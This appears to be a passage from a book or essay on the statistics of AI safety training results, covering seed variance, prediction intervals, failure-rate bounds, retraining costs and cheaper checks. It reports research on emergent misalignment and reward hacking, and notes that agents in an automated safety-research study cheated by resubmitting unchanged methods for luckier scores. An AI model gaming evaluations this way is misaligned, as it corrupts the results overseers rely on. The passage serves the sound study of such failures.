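In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on their own improved answers to sensitive questions, to make them more helpful without making them less safe. Most comparisons between fine-tuned models were significant at p < 0.001, but the tests accounted for random variation between prompts, not between training runs. The team also tested a version without any training, in which the model rewrites the question and its answer at the time of use. That version made six of seven models more helpful on both datasets, and training seeds cannot explain this result.

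Using the same seed for both models does not remove the problem either. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each of their eight models only once per dataset. For 12 of the 13 datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, using the same seed. Domingues and colleagues write that a difference between a model and its control therefore cannot come from training randomness. But the two models receive different answers from the first update on, so the same seed may help one and hurt the other. If each score has a standard deviation of σ between seeds, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores when the seed is shared, the difference has a standard deviation of

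$$\sigma_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If two scores each have a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points across seeds, the standard deviation of their difference is 2.2 points when their correlation (ρ) is 0.9 and 7.1 points when ρ is zero. It would be zero only if the scores were perfectly correlated, and measuring ρ requires several seeds.

This objection is weaker against the study's general finding. Misalignment stayed near zero in the controls, so seeds are very unlikely to have caused the broad pattern. Averaging over many separately trained models also reduces seed noise. If σ is 5 points and the runs are independent, the standard error from retraining is 5 points for a single model–dataset pair, 1.4 points for one model's average over 13 datasets, and 0.5 points for the average over all 104 pairs.

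### Predicting the next run

Four runs from Yu and colleagues' study of refusal circuits show how much harder it is to predict one model than an average. On the Llama models trained with their method, 5.5% of harmful requests succeeded on average, with a standard deviation s of 3.3 points between seeds. The 95% intervals are

$$\text{method's average: } \bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{next model: } \bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

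For four runs, t is 3.18. The interval for the method's average runs from 0.2% to 10.8%, while the interval for the next model extends up to 17.2%. The lower end of the second interval falls below zero, so the bell curve is only a rough fit. With more runs, the width of the interval for the average would shrink towards zero, but the interval for the next model would not, because individual runs would still differ from one another. A developer with only one run cannot estimate s, and so cannot calculate either interval.

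These formulas don't suit outcomes that are nearly all or nothing, like the hacking and honest runs in *hacktrace*. Developers can instead use the formula for harmless answers, with n as the number of clean training runs.

| Clean runs | Chance of this result if one run in ten goes bad | Rates of bad runs excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Above 95% |
| 3 | 73% | Above 63% |
| 5 | 59% | Above 45% |
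| 10 | 35% | Above 26% |
| 29 | 5% | Above 10% |
| 59 | 0.2% | Above 5% |

If one run in ten fails, a developer who trains with three seeds, a common number in the experiments above, would therefore see no failures about three times out of four. The figures in the table are also correct only if the tests detect every bad run. If the tests miss one bad run in five, three clean runs rule out only failure rates above 79%.

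A developer may have good reasons to expect a low failure rate before seeing any of these runs. Suppose experience with similar recipes counts as much as 20 runs, one of them bad, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1/20, or 5%. Three more clean runs lower the estimate to 1/23, or 4.3%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier experience, so the argument depends on how similar those recipes were to the current one.

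One run can still be enough for a warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cybersecurity capability, which led OpenAI to strengthen its protections. Developers who find a dangerous capability in one model know that the training recipe can produce it, but they can't rule it out just because one run didn't produce it.

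Developers also use the assessment of one model to judge another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the company had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, that Opus 5 is not more capable overall, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is stronger than an inference from the training method alone, because Anthropic also tested Opus 5. But any error in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the conclusion about Opus 5. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. New evidence about some models can change how confident a developer should be in others.

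### How many runs stand behind published claims

To support a claim about one released model, developers need only the run that produced that model. Research papers more often make claims about methods, and the number of runs supporting those claims varies even within one paper.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model with each method for about 30 minutes, and ranked the methods by their scores on several safety benchmarks.

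| Claim | Training behind it |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on bad advice makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned (Wang and colleagues) | Three seeds per dataset |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards bad advice does the same to o3-mini (Wang and colleagues) | Four domains, no number of seeds in the description of the experiment |
| Models with similar misalignment rates misbehave in different ways (Domingues and colleagues) | One run per model and dataset |
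| Automated researchers find methods that reduce misbehaviour (Chen and colleagues) | One search per kind of misbehaviour, with 44 to 221 methods proposed in each |
| Experienced researchers' ideas do less well (Chen and colleagues) | Three seeds per idea |
| The agents benefit from sharing results (Chen and colleagues) | One search per condition |

In a search this large, luck alone can raise the top score a lot. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would on average land about 8 points above its true level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison with human researchers. The human researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

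They reduced the problem by testing the winning methods on ten benchmarks that the agents had never seen. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. If each result had been a coin toss, this would happen once in 1,024 times, so the searches very probably tend to find useful methods. It is less certain how reliably any single winning method works. On deception, in a separate audit by another AI model where lower scores are safer, the winning method scored 5.7 and a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, with margins of error of about 0.6. Luck may have decided much of the order in the top half, though the team lists several other possible explanations and treats the question as open.

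Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those 39 an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score. One of these lucky repeats reached the top three of its ranking. Human researchers can do the same unintentionally by rerunning disappointing experiments more often than successful ones.

The paper's weakest evidence is about the agents' working conditions. Agents with a shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect safety score, compared with 17.1% for agents without one. Chen and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because scores varied more between repeated searches under one condition than between conditions.

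### What retraining costs

Researchers who train one model per condition usually lack the resources to train many more. Zheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter coding run took more than 11,000 processor-hours. Excluding a 10% failure rate would require 29 runs without a failure, or about 327,000 processor-hours. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment was much smaller, but it still needed more seeds than they had the resources to run. Chen and colleagues write that separating the effects of the agents' working conditions would require many more searches.

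Repeating the training may become more expensive as the behaviour of interest becomes harder to observe. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers will need many of these long runs to see them reliably. Repeating the training would then multiply the cost of testing, because each trained model would need its own set of long runs.

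A developer with a fixed budget and one model to release should probably spend most of that budget on testing the model. In the example above, good tests cut the risk from 10% to 1.1%, whereas nine more training runs without tests would leave it at 10%. Retraining is more valuable when a developer plans to use a method many times or recommends it to others as a safety measure.

### Cheaper substitutes

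Small models make it practical to repeat a training run many times. At 30 minutes per run, 59 runs of one of Chen and colleagues' methods would take about 30 processor-hours, and if all were clean, they would exclude a failure rate above 5% for that small model. Applying this result to a large model requires assuming that the same limit holds there. Chen and colleagues' selected methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which supports the direction of the effect but doesn't give a failure rate at the larger size. Few of the methods used reinforcement learning because of the 30-minute limit, so such short experiments provide little evidence about the type of training in which *hacktrace* found such different outcomes.

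Developers can also repeat only the last stage of training. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the checkpoint's score on a safety audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. At that pace, training on the winning data ten more times would take about 12 hours, so repeating this stage is practical even for a very capable model. The original 50 attempts don't measure seed variance because they used different data.

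Repeats from one checkpoint also leave out any variation that arose before it. If the early and late stages contribute independently, then

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{early}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{late}}^2$$

If the early stages of training contribute a standard deviation of 4 points and the last stage contributes 2, complete runs would vary by about 4.5 points, but repeats of the last stage would show only 2. Repeating only the last stage is no drawback if the next model will start from the same checkpoint, but if the developer pretrains a new model, the repeats may miss the larger part of the variation. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains from their methods survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might run after the repeated stage.

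Intermediate checkpoints require almost no extra compute, because the training run produces them anyway. In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, misalignment increased during training, so testing an early checkpoint would have understated it. Later checkpoints also gave more incoherent answers, so the team used the last checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers and less than 15% under a looser definition of incoherence. A different limit could have led them to a different checkpoint and misalignment rate. Saving and testing many checkpoints shows when a behaviour begins and lets a developer return to an earlier model. But 20 checkpoints from one run share a seed and a training history, so they count as one run in the table of clean runs.

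Developers can sometimes detect misalignment earlier by measuring a model's internal activity than by testing its answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to extract about 2.1 million of them. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In some cases, the feature's activity rose before the team's ordinary tests found any misalignment. A developer could monitor such a feature throughout a run, but the team found this one by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so a new kind of failure might not activate it.

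Published code and logs let other people repeat a training run. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, and each agent had to describe its method before seeing the result. A second AI model rejected descriptions that left out a setting needed to reproduce the run. Verma labels every number in his book with the strength of the evidence and cites the record of the run. Such records help others find errors that repeated runs would share, like the reversed reward of 2019. But they don't show that a result is repeatable. Someone has to repeat it, and few outsiders have the weights or the computing power to do so for a leading commercial model.

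Verma remarks that the published record of reinforcement learning on language models consists of the small fraction of runs that worked. A developer can also use its logs to report how many runs it started, how many it abandoned and why, without training anything new. If a released model was the only one of ten to pass the safety tests, the nine that failed are the best available evidence of how the next run would turn out.
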